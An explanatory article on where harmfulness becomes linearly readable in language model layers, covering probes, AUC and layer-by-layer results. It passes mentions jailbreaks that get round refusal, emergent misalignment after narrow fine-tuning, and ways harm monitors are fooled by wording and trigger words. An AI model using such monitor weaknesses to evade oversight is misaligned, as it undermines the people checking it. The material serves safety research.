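# At which layers harmfulness becomes linearly decodable in language models

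## What does it mean that harmfulness can be read from a layer?

Harmfulness is *linearly decodable* at a layer of a language model if a linear classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones using only that layer's *activations*, the numbers the model computes there. The classifier must do better than chance on prompts outside its training set. A model passes each prompt through dozens of layers in sequence, so researchers can fit a classifier at each layer to see how early the separation appears, where it is sharpest, and whether it lasts to the final layer.

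Chat models sometimes comply with requests they should refuse, often because of a *jailbreak* (a prompt built to get round refusal), and sometimes refuse harmless ones. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that the replies alone don't show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and still failed to refuse. One practical use of reading activations is to tell these cases apart, but that requires care about exactly what is being read.

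### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the tokens so far, and writes a reply by repeating this step. To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

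Each layer contains two modules. The *attention* module at a given position reads the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and so carries information from word to word. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Neither module replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running vector the *residual stream*. If xₗ is the residual stream entering layer l at some position, aₗ the attention output and mₗ the MLP output, then

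x′ₗ = xₗ + aₗ

xₗ₊₁ = x′ₗ + mₗ

The MLP reads a residual stream that already includes attention's output from the same layer. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus everything earlier modules have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. As Elhage and colleagues note, information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so a classifier at layer 25 may pick up a signal that attention added at layer 8 and no module has changed since.

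"At a layer" can mean two things in this literature. Most often the classifier reads the residual stream itself. Weng and colleagues also read the attention and MLP outputs separately, before they are added to the stream. As a separate measurement, they compare how well the stream separates the prompts before and after the addition. An MLP output can contain a lot of information about harm and still add nothing new if the stream already contained the same information.

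### Which token, and how deep

Software usually wraps a user's message in a *chat template* before a chat model receives it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical layout: a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Each token in this sequence has its own residual stream, so a study has to choose which to read.

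*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two positions that come up often. The *last instruction token* is the final token of the user's own text. The *last prompt token* is the final token of the template, and the model uses the stream there to compute its probabilities for the first token of the reply. Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the last instruction token is the earliest position where the stream can reflect the whole request. In one of the paper's examples, "how to kill the lights in my room?", no layer has access to "lights" at the word "kill". The last prompt token also has access to the whole request, along with the template text that follows it.

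Models differ in their number of layers, so comparing depth across them also requires a common scale. *Relative depth* is the layer index divided by the index of the last layer. With layers numbered from 0 to L − 1, this is l/(L − 1), the form Weng and colleagues use, and it runs from 0 to 1. Layer 8 of a 32-layer model is at 8/31, or about 0.26, which corresponds to about layer 20 in an 80-layer model. Two models don't necessarily do the same work at the same relative depth. Raw layer numbers can also differ between papers. Zhao and colleagues number the stream by the layer it has just left, while Arditi and colleagues number it by the layer it is about to enter, so their labels for the same vector can differ by one.

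### Probes and mean differences

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations from one layer to predict a label, here harmful or harmless. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

P(harmful | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels while the language model stays fixed. Each layer gets its own probe. *NeuroBreak* (2025), a system for analysing jailbreaks, is a typical case. It trained each layer's probe on 3,600 labelled samples and evaluated it on 400 others.

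The separate evaluation set is essential because a probe on a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has 4,096 weights, which is normally enough to fit any labelling of 3,600 prompts perfectly, even one assigned by coin flips. Only success on new prompts shows that the activations contain a pattern related to the labels. As a second check, Weng and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, and these stayed near chance.

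The classifier is kept linear because a large neural network trained on early activations might learn to identify harmful requests itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model under study. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Linearity also matters because attention and MLP modules read from the residual stream through linear projections (after a rescaling step), so later layers could extract whatever a probe can, though they may not do so.

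The *difference-of-means direction* requires no training. It is a vector r, equal to the average activation of the harmful prompts at a given layer and position minus the average activation of the harmless prompts there. This vector points from "typical harmless" to "typical harmful", and the projection r · h serves as a score for any new prompt. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute one such vector for every layer and every template position after the instruction.

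Neither method identifies a unique harmfulness direction in a model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found separating directions in 12 models, then compared two mean-difference directions from the same layer. One was computed from the last token of the templated prompt, and the other from max-pooled activations, which take the largest value of each coordinate across token positions. The two directions were nearly at right angles, and removing the last-token direction left the other essentially intact. A good probe therefore shows that a direction separates these prompts when they are read in a particular way, but it doesn't show that this direction is the variable the model computes with.

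### AUC

A probe produces scores, and turning scores into verdicts takes a threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. The usual way to avoid choosing a threshold is to report the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025) explain in *Ready to ROC?* that a value below 0.5 means the scores systematically run in the wrong direction.

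For well-behaved scores the AUC follows from a single number. Suppose that harmful prompts have normally distributed scores with mean μ₁, harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean μ₀, and both have standard deviation σ. Draw one of each. The difference between the two scores is again normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

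AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/(σ√2)) = Φ(d/√2)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and d is the gap between the means in standard deviations. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the result for medical risk scores, and *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves it for linear probes. Some studies report accuracy instead of AUC, but each can be converted to the other under the same assumptions. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) gives the lowest achievable error rate, averaged over the two classes, as Φ(−d/2). The last column follows from this formula when there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

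| Gap d (standard deviations) | AUC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 93% |

For a sense of scale, Austin and Steyerberg measured how well age alone ranked patients who died within 30 days above those who survived, among 9,298 people hospitalized with a heart attack. The AUC was 0.759, close to the 0.760 their formula predicted and about what a gap of one standard deviation produces.

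The table also shows that AUC flattens near its maximum. Raising d from 3 to 4 increases separation as much as raising it from 1 to 2, but it moves the AUC only from 0.983 to 0.998. If the AUC climbs to 0.98 and then looks level across the remaining layers, the signal may still be growing. The formula is also less reliable at high AUCs. In Austin and Steyerberg's simulations, it was very accurate for AUCs below roughly 0.8 to 0.9 and became less accurate as the scores became more skewed.

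A trained probe can beat the difference of means on the same activations because it can give less weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose the harmful and harmless means differ by 1 in each of two independent coordinates. Within each class, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because it varies with the topic of the request. The difference-of-means direction weights them equally. The gap along it is 2 and the standard deviation is √10, so d, the gap divided by the standard deviation, is 0.63 and the AUC is 0.67. The best linear direction gives the noisy coordinate one ninth of the weight of the other, which raises d to 1.05 and the AUC to 0.77. Two studies of the same layer can therefore report AUCs that differ by 0.10 only because they used different methods to choose the direction.

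### Harmfulness, refusal and refusal words

Determining what the label stands for is a separate, harder problem. Researchers in this area measure three different things under similar names.

A *harmfulness signal* is a difference in activations that tracks whether the request is harmful, regardless of how the model responds. The labels for harmfulness come from the dataset. A *refusal signal* tracks whether the model is about to refuse, regardless of the request. To label refusals, researchers let the model answer and check the reply, often just by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

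The *refusal score* measures support for refusal words in the output vocabulary, without a probe. To compute it, researchers convert an intermediate activation into next-token scores with the model's own output matrix (the logit lens), then subtract the score of tokens that open a compliant reply from the score of tokens that open a refusal. Weng and colleagues call their version the Refusal Evidence Score. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal score" for whether the finished reply contains a stock refusal phrase, so the term's meaning depends on the study. A refusal signal differs from the refusal score because a probe can use any direction in the residual stream, while the score reflects only the directions that the output matrix turns into the chosen words. A probe could therefore, in principle, predict refusal perfectly from a middle layer where "sorry" scores no higher than "sure".

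On ordinary test sets, the harmfulness and refusal labels are almost identical. The harmful prompts are usually blunt requests from collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones are everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Chat models have gone through *post-training*, the instruction and safety training that turns a base model into an assistant, and they refuse most of these harmful prompts and answer most of the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues measured refusal rates on AdvBench of 100% for Llama-2-Chat 7B, 98% for Qwen2-Instruct 7B and 96% for Llama-3-Instruct 8B. Arditi and colleagues report that chat models typically do not refuse the Alpaca instructions.

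If a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful prompts, matching the Qwen2 figure, and answers all of 100 harmless ones, the labels "harmful" and "refused" differ on only two of the 200 prompts. A probe that perfectly detected the coming refusal, and nothing else, would score 99% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99 as a detector of harmfulness. No amount of extra data of the same kind would reveal that it was detecting refusal instead. Telling the two signals apart requires harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

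This ambiguity also appears in the field's terminology. Arditi and colleagues subtract the mean activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful prompts at template tokens and call the result a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues do the same subtraction at the last instruction token but call the result a harmfulness direction. The different names are based on further evidence about what each vector does.

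Whether information about harmfulness is present at a layer is a separate question from whether it determines the reply there. Probes and the refusal score help answer the first question. As Weng and colleagues put it, recognising harmfulness does not imply that the model will use that information to refuse. The residual stream can carry a signal through twenty layers that never use it. Answering the second question requires an intervention, which means changing the activations at a layer and measuring whether the reply changes. Activation patching, for instance, replaces them with the matching activations from another prompt.

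## At which layers does harmfulness become readable, and where does the signal peak?

Many studies have measured how readable harmfulness is at each layer, and their results disagree. In some, probes are almost perfect after the first few layers and stay that way to the end. In others, the signal grows until the last few layers, or peaks past the middle and then weakens slightly. Differences between models explain only part of this, because studies of Llama-3.1-8B alone find the strongest signal at different depths. The results also depend on the choice of prompts, labels and measure.

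### Near-perfect after a few layers

The early-layer result goes back to *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), in which Zhou, Yu and colleagues fitted two simple classifiers at every layer of models from five families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons, which can also learn curved boundaries. The harmful prompts came from three public collections, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. The researchers sampled 500 prompts, held out 30% for testing and gave the classifiers the residual stream at the last token.

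Both classifiers scored close to chance on the embeddings, before any layer had run. Accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% within a few more. Base models gave about the same results.

Zhou and colleagues treat the chance-level score on the embeddings as evidence that their classifiers don't overfit, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In chat format every prompt ends with the same template token, so the embedding at the last position is identical for every prompt and no classifier could separate them. In a follow-up test with jailbreak prompts as a third class, the SVM scored exactly 0.313 on the embeddings of all ten models, as it would if it gave every prompt the same label. In a second check, with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to about 50% for most models but reached 67% for Mistral and Llama-3 in chat format. This excess more likely reflects a flaw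 in the test than the models' attention design, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may be responsible, because no property of a model should let a classifier predict random labels for prompts it hasn't seen.

Later studies also found strong early signals. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate probes for subcategories of harm. Their AUC averaged about 0.97 and was at least 0.94 at every layer except layer 2. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained single-layer probes on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using activations from before the models wrote anything. The AUC was about 0.9 in both the early and final layers. Their label was slightly different, since the probes predicted whether an input would draw a harmful reply. The most informative layer varied with model family and size, so Goel et al. combined scores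 from all layers.

### Growth with depth

Other probes start lower and improve for longer. In *NeuroBreak*, probe accuracy ranged from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. The prompts came from the attack-enhanced part of SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, which disguises harmful questions with role-play, rewording or added strings of text. With 400 evaluation samples, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points or less, so sampling noise can't explain the 17-point gap.

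*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) probed four models on two datasets of 400 and 600 posts. The AUC increased through the layers and peaked at 93–97% of the network's depth. These probes had to detect self-harm in a post rather than a harmful request. On one dataset, most of the self-harm posts they missed used figurative language, referred to pop culture, or had a legal or news context.

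Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured growth differently. They computed a separate harm direction vₗ for each layer l by linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which takes the difference of means and gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same class vary a lot:

vₗ ∝ Sₗ⁻¹(μₗ,harmful − μₗ,harmless)

Here μₗ,harmful and μₗ,harmless are the mean activations of the two classes, and Sₗ describes the variation within them. They then recorded the cosine between this direction and the activation hₗ of each prompt at its last token:

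pₗ = (hₗ · vₗ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖vₗ‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine stayed near zero until about layer 8 of 32, rose steadily through the middle layers, and reached about 0.4 or more by the end. For harmless prompts, it stayed flat or oscillated around zero. Mohammad and Bayazıt report the same pattern in Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B.

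This workshop paper's reporting is rough in places. It uses the trajectories to build a detector of harmful prompts and compares it with four guard models (separate safety classifiers). The main results table lists these only as Guard A to D, though an appendix names them. Two tables also give different scores, 77.9 and 83.6, for a simpler baseline on the WildGuardMix dataset with Llama-3.1-8B. The new detector scores 86.3, so its lead could be 8.4 points or 2.7. These problems weaken the evidence for the detector more than the evidence for the shape of the trajectories.

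### A peak past the middle

A curve that rises and then falls appears in work on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six such datasets. Each model answered 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, and GPT-4o mini rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers trained probes to distinguish answers rated 3 or higher from the rest.

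The AUC of these probes ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. It peaked around layers 32 to 48 and declined slightly around the last layers. Qwen 2.5 32B has 64 layers, so the peak lies about 50% to 75% of the way through the model.

Unlike the other experiments, this one labels the model's answers, and two answers to the same innocent question can carry different labels. It also averages activations over the answer's tokens, while Zhou and colleagues and Mohammad and Bayazıt use activations from a single prompt token. The peak in the middle layers therefore concerns harmful text the model writes, and may not hold for harmful requests it reads.

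A second probe on the same models shows how much the results depend on the label. Weckauff and colleagues also asked each model to rate itself on scales such as harmful to harmless, then trained probes to predict whether the self-rating leaned towards misaligned. These probes had an AUC above 0.9 from layer 8 onward, with almost no variation between layers or models. A likely reason is that many of the self-ratings were numbers or choices between two labels. Such a rating is nearly explicit in the answer's tokens, so a probe that reads them needs little further processing by the model.

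### What accuracy and AUC conceal

If scores are roughly normal, converting accuracy and AUC into d, the gap between the two classes' mean scores in standard deviations, allows a rough comparison between studies that report different measures. With classes of equal size, *NeuroBreak*'s rise in accuracy from 76% to 93% corresponds to a rise in d from 1.4 to 2.9, or in AUC from 0.84 to 0.98. Zhou and colleagues passed 95% accuracy, equivalent to a d of 3.3, within a few layers, so their early layers separated their prompts better than *NeuroBreak*'s best layer separated its own. A difference that large is hard to attribute to depth. The most likely explanation is that Zhou and colleagues compared mostly blunt harmful requests with everyday questions, while *NeuroBreak* used disguised harmful requests.

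Easy prompts can also produce a flat curve while the signal keeps growing, because accuracy and AUC level off near their maximum. Suppose d doubles from 4 at layer 5 to 8 at layer 25. The AUC rises from 0.998 to within one part in 100 million of 1. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, there are 10,000 harmful-harmless pairs. About 23 of those pairs would be in the wrong order at layer 5, and almost certainly none at layer 25. The two layers look the same on an ordinary chart, although the signal at layer 25 could withstand twice as much noise.

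The results of Goel and colleagues need a different explanation. An AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a d of 1.8, which leaves plenty of room for a higher AUC. The AUC of the final layers would have been visibly higher if they had separated these inputs much better than the early layers did. A layer in between may have done better than both.

A ceiling also makes the location of the peak arbitrary. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) shows this for hallucination rather than harmfulness. Its probes on a Llama model peaked at layers 14 to 17 on three natural-language datasets and at layer 28 on a synthetic one. On the synthetic dataset, the AUC reached 1.000 at several late layers, so layer 28 was one of several tied for the highest score.

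The same problem affects Weng and colleagues' comparison of the residual stream before and after each module adds its output. If AUC is already 0.99, a module can raise it by at most 0.01, however much it increases the distance between the classes. A small gain in a late layer can therefore mean either that the module contributed little or that AUC was already near its maximum.

The choice of classifier can also change the onset layer. In Zhou and colleagues' three-class test, where chance is 33%, the SVM reached 39% accuracy after the first layer of one Mistral 7B model, while the small neural network reached 98%. The SVM reached 98% three layers later. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the network passed 95% after the first layer and the SVM only after the sixth. The SVM's later onset is the relevant one here because linear decodability means that a linear classifier succeeds.

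The reason the SVM did so badly in the early layers is less clear. The classes may have needed a curved boundary there, or the SVM may have been poorly tuned to the size of the early activations. Most probes penalize large weights to limit overfitting. If activations are small, a probe needs large weights to separate the classes, so a fixed penalty can prevent it from learning a separation that is present. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that this penalty behaved erratically across layers unless the researchers first rescaled the activations. If a linear probe on unscaled activations detects harmfulness only in later layers, that may therefore reflect growth in the size of the residual stream rather than the point where harmfulness enters it.

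### Why a cosine near zero can still separate

The growth curve of Mohammad and Bayazıt has a different weakness, because the average cosine doesn't measure the spread within the harmful prompts or within the harmless ones. Separation depends on the gap between the two groups relative to that spread, so an average cosine near zero in the first eight layers doesn't show that these layers contain little information about harm.

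Consider an invented model with these two layers:

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, harmful prompts | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Mean cosine, harmless prompts | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Gap d (standard deviations) | 10 | 2 |
| AUC | above 0.999999 | 0.92 |

The average cosine is twenty times larger in the late layer than in the early layer, but the separation between harmful and harmless prompts is only a fifth as large. A threshold at 0.01 in the early layer would misclassify fewer than one prompt in a million, while the best threshold in the late layer would misclassify about one in six. On a plot of average cosines, however, the early layer appears to have no signal and the late layer a strong one.

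The cosine can be this small even when harmful and harmless prompts differ clearly along the harm direction. It divides the part of the activation along that direction by the length of the whole activation, which also reflects the text's topic, grammar and position. Suppose the part along the harm direction is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the rest of the activation has length 50, the cosine for a typical harmful prompt is 1/√(1 + 50²), or 0.02, with a spread of 0.002, as in the early layer of the table. If the rest has length 2.3, the cosine is 0.4, though the harm component hasn't changed. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size, so an average of 0.02 looks like no relation at all.

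The cosines at different layers aren't on a common scale either. Mohammad and Bayazıt normalise both vectors, which removes differences in length, but each layer still has its own direction vₗ. LDA adapts this direction to the noise at that layer. It may align with a large, stable part of the activation at one layer, but be nearly orthogonal to most of the activation at the next because that part varies too much between prompts of the same class. A rise in cosine from 0.1 to 0.3 can therefore come from a change in the direction, in the harm signal, or in anything else in the residual stream. *NeuroBreak* uses probes to convert representations at different layers into a shared label because the representations are not directly comparable.

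Mohammad and Bayazıt also argue mathematically for the rise. They assume that the squared gap between the classes, divided by the variance within them, never decreases with depth, and conclude that the average cosine of harmful prompts never decreases either. The conclusion doesn't follow, so the evidence for a rising trajectory is the measurements alone. If the gap halves from 0.02 to 0.01 while the standard deviation falls from 0.002 to 0.0005, the ratio rises from 100 to 400 even though the average cosine has halved.

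Other results in their paper show that the early layers are informative. They trained a small classifier on summary features of the trajectory, such as its slope, and tested it with different subsets of layers. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts caught, on a scale from 0 to 100. The classifier scored 80.4 using only the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, most of which have average cosines near zero, and 86.3 using all 32 layers.

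When the researchers replaced the fitted directions with random ones at every layer, the score fell from 86.3 to 77.2. They take this drop as proof that the harm direction matters, and the fitted directions do improve the result. But 77.2 is a high score for directions chosen without reference to harm. It suggests that harmful and harmless prompts in these benchmarks differ in many directions, possibly because of properties such as length and style that have little to do with harm. The first ten layers scored only 3.2 points higher than random directions.

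Visual methods can also make harmfulness seem to become readable later than it does. Zhou and colleagues used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours close together. In most of their chat models, a clear boundary between harmful and harmless prompts appeared only after eight or nine layers, although their classifiers had passed 95% accuracy several layers earlier. In those earlier layers, the separation was too small compared with other differences between prompts to show up on the map.

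### Harder comparisons change the curve

The choice of harmless prompts used to train a probe can change its results across all layers. *TERM* (2026) compared three harmful datasets (AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench) with school mathematics problems from GSM8K and with a set of harmless instructions. AUC was usually high across broad regions of the network when the harmless prompts were mathematics problems, but lower in many layers when they were instructions. Several curves had sharp local drops, and some approached or fell below 0.5.

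Both comparisons used the same models and harmful prompts, so the difference comes from the harmless prompts. A mathematics problem differs from a request for malware in subject, vocabulary and form, and many early layers could encode these differences without representing harm. An ordinary instruction has the same form as a harmful one, so fewer differences unrelated to harm separate the two.

Even two sets of harmless prompts can be easy to separate. Zhou and colleagues trained the same classifiers to tell whether a harmless prompt had been written by GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Accuracy averaged about 95% across layers, close to their accuracy at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The two sets covered very similar topics, though Claude's prompts averaged 14 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 10. High accuracy in early layers therefore shows that the model's activations differ between two sets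 of text, but the difference need not be harmfulness.

The hardest comparisons use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in one independent set. The best layer can also depend on which harmless prompts are used, so *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* selected separate peak layers for the easy and hard comparisons in each of its two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. A probe may perform best at a given layer on easy prompts because it relies on a cue that the hard prompts remove.

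The type of harm has a similar effect. Mohammad and Bayazıt defined the onset layer as the first layer where a prompt's cosine with the harm direction exceeds a fixed threshold, the 90th percentile of the training trajectories. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average onset was layer 9.1 for violence, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. The order was the same in OLMo2-7B. A later onset for stereotypes is plausible because violent requests often contain explicit words, while recognising a stereotype may require combining several parts of a sentence. But these onsets mark where alignment with the harm direction becomes large, and a probe trained to detect stereotypes might succeed much earlier.

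### How far the middle-layer claim holds

On the usual test sets, harmful prompts first become separable before the middle layers, although a common summary of this research places harmfulness in the middle. Zhou and colleagues found near-perfect classification well before that point, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* reports flat profiles across layers, which show no special role for the middle ones.

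The claim does better on harder prompts, if it concerns where a probe works best. The most direct evidence comes from Mohammad and Bayazıt, who tested different groups of layers with the same classifier and benchmarks:

| Layers used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| 11 to 21 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| 22 to the last | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
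| Last layer only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |

*Average F1 of the harmful-prompt classifier in Mohammad and Bayazıt's experiments.*

The middle layers score about four points higher than the first ten in every model. They score slightly lower than the late layers in two models and slightly higher in one. Differences of less than a point probably mean little, since Mistral's last layer alone scores higher than the whole late group that contains it. The small advantage of the best single layer over the last one therefore doesn't establish that the signal peaks before the end, especially since picking the best of 32 layers would produce some advantage by luck alone.

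The exact layer where the signal peaks may depend on preprocessing. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four models for 16 kinds of task, such as logical reasoning, using 215 prompts. The fine-grained ordering from standardised activations had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the ordering from raw activations, and 0.101 with the ordering from activations scaled to unit length. Bouwens therefore recommends comparing broad early, middle and late phases instead of exact layers. Tasks and harmfulness are different labels, but the same caution applies to any study that names a single best layer from a few hundred prompts.

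Researchers who build detectors also disagree about which layer to read. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reads Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B at about two-thirds of their depth, where it places the clearest linear distinction between malicious and benign inputs. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reads Llama-3.1-8B at layer 31, its last, on the grounds that late layers of Llama models perform competitively when test data differ from training data. The detector's training data come from 29 public datasets and include prompt injections and scam messages as well as harmful requests. Both choices are compatible with a broad plateau that begins before the middle layer and extends to the last, with the best layer depending on the data.

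For difficult requests, the probe evidence suggests that harmfulness is less readable in the first third of the network than in the rest, but it does not favour the middle layers over the late ones. The evidence for a middle peak followed by a decline is clearer for harmful answers, in the fine-tuned Qwen models. The cosine trajectories favour the last layers, but they measure how closely activations align with a direction, which can increase even as harmful and harmless prompts become harder to separate.

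## Does the probe read harmfulness or only the wording?

Harmful requests tend to contain different words from everyday ones, so a probe can score well by detecting those words. The near-perfect accuracy that Zhou and colleagues found after a few layers might mean that the model represents harmfulness by then, or only that the probe detects words like "bomb" and "hack". Both explanations predict the same scores on ordinary test sets, so telling them apart requires tests in which the wording doesn't predict the label.

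### What a single attention layer can do

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) points out that the template tokens after the user's text are identical for every request. A probe on the embedding of the last prompt token therefore gives every prompt the same score and performs at chance, whether the model distinguishes harmful requests perfectly or has random weights.

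The argument depends on the template, because in raw text the last token can differ between prompts. If one dataset's prompts mostly end in question marks and another's in full stops, a probe could tell the datasets apart before any layer has run.

The first attention module changes the situation at once. Its output at the last position is built from weighted averages of vectors from all positions. One such average is

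a = Σⱼ αⱼ v(tⱼ)

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, v(tⱼ) is a vector that the module computes from that token's embedding, and the weights αⱼ add up to 1. In the simplest case, a prompt of n tokens has equal weights of 1/n. The weighted sum that the probe computes is then

w · a = (1/n) Σₜ c(t) [w · v(t)]

where c(t) is the number of times token t occurs in the prompt. This is a word-count classifier. Each word contributes a fixed amount, w · v(t), and training can make that amount positive for "bomb" and negative for "recipe".

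Word order has no effect on this score. "Write a threat to my boss about the report" and "Write a report to my boss about the threat" contain the same words, so equal weights give them the same output and no probe can tell them apart, even though only the first asks for something harmful. Real attention modules weight words unevenly and take account of position, and the MLP that follows can respond to combinations of words. Even so, each v(tⱼ) in the first layer comes from a single token, because no earlier layer has added context. The jump to almost 80% accuracy after the first layer in Zhou and colleagues' models therefore doesn't require any understanding of the request.

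Word counts alone can separate harmful from harmless text fairly well on the usual datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained naive Bayes classifiers, which used only counts of words and short word sequences, to separate common harmful and harmless collections. Most scored above 95%, against at least 98% for probes on the same data. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, used TF-IDF, a form of word counting that gives less weight to words found in many prompts, to detect toxic text and jailbreaks, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98. On sentiment, where negative words can form a positive phrase such as "not bad", the AUC was only 0.83, against 0.97 for a classifier that used activations.

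### Probes that learn phrasing and trigger words

To test what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o "clean" four harmful datasets by replacing the dangerous content with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They had trained the probes on the original harmful prompts and on ordinary instructions from Alpaca or Dolly. The correct label for a cleaned prompt was "harmless".

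Probes trained with Dolly as the harmless set still flagged between 63% and 87% of the prompts that no longer asked for anything harmful. Their accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original data by 63 to 81 points in Gemma-3-4B, 74 to 86 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 68 to 82 points in Qwen2.5-14B.

Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to two cues. One is the *instruction pattern*, the typical phrasing of prompts in a harmful dataset. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts without changing their innocent content, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The other cue is *trigger words*. The XSTest benchmark includes safe prompts like "How to kill a Python process", and the probes misclassified 40% to 80% of its safe prompts as harmful.

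These experiments show that a probe's success at separating AdvBench from Alpaca prompts is poor evidence for a representation of harm, though they don't rule one out. The training data contained no harmless prompts with AdvBench's phrasing, so phrasing separated the classes as well as harmfulness did. The probes did respond to content to some extent. The Dolly-trained probes classified 14% to 37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless even though those prompts kept the original phrasing, most likely because of the replaced words.

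Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models were right at least 96.5% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, the models classified the original prompts, which naive Bayes also classifies well. Their accuracy on the cleaned prompts would be a harder and more informative test of this conclusion.

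A similar loss appears in *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), the study of harm subcategories whose probes had an almost flat profile across layers. The researchers trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one per subcategory, each with ten harmful prompts and ten Alpaca prompts. Mean accuracy was 0.90 on test data from the same sources. Accuracy was 0.65 on HarmBench requests and GSM8K mathematics problems, which were not used in training. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first averages over individual probes and the second comes from a combined classifier that takes the highest of the 55 scores. Taking the highest score should, if anything, produce too many false alarms, but the main failure was missed HarmBench requests.

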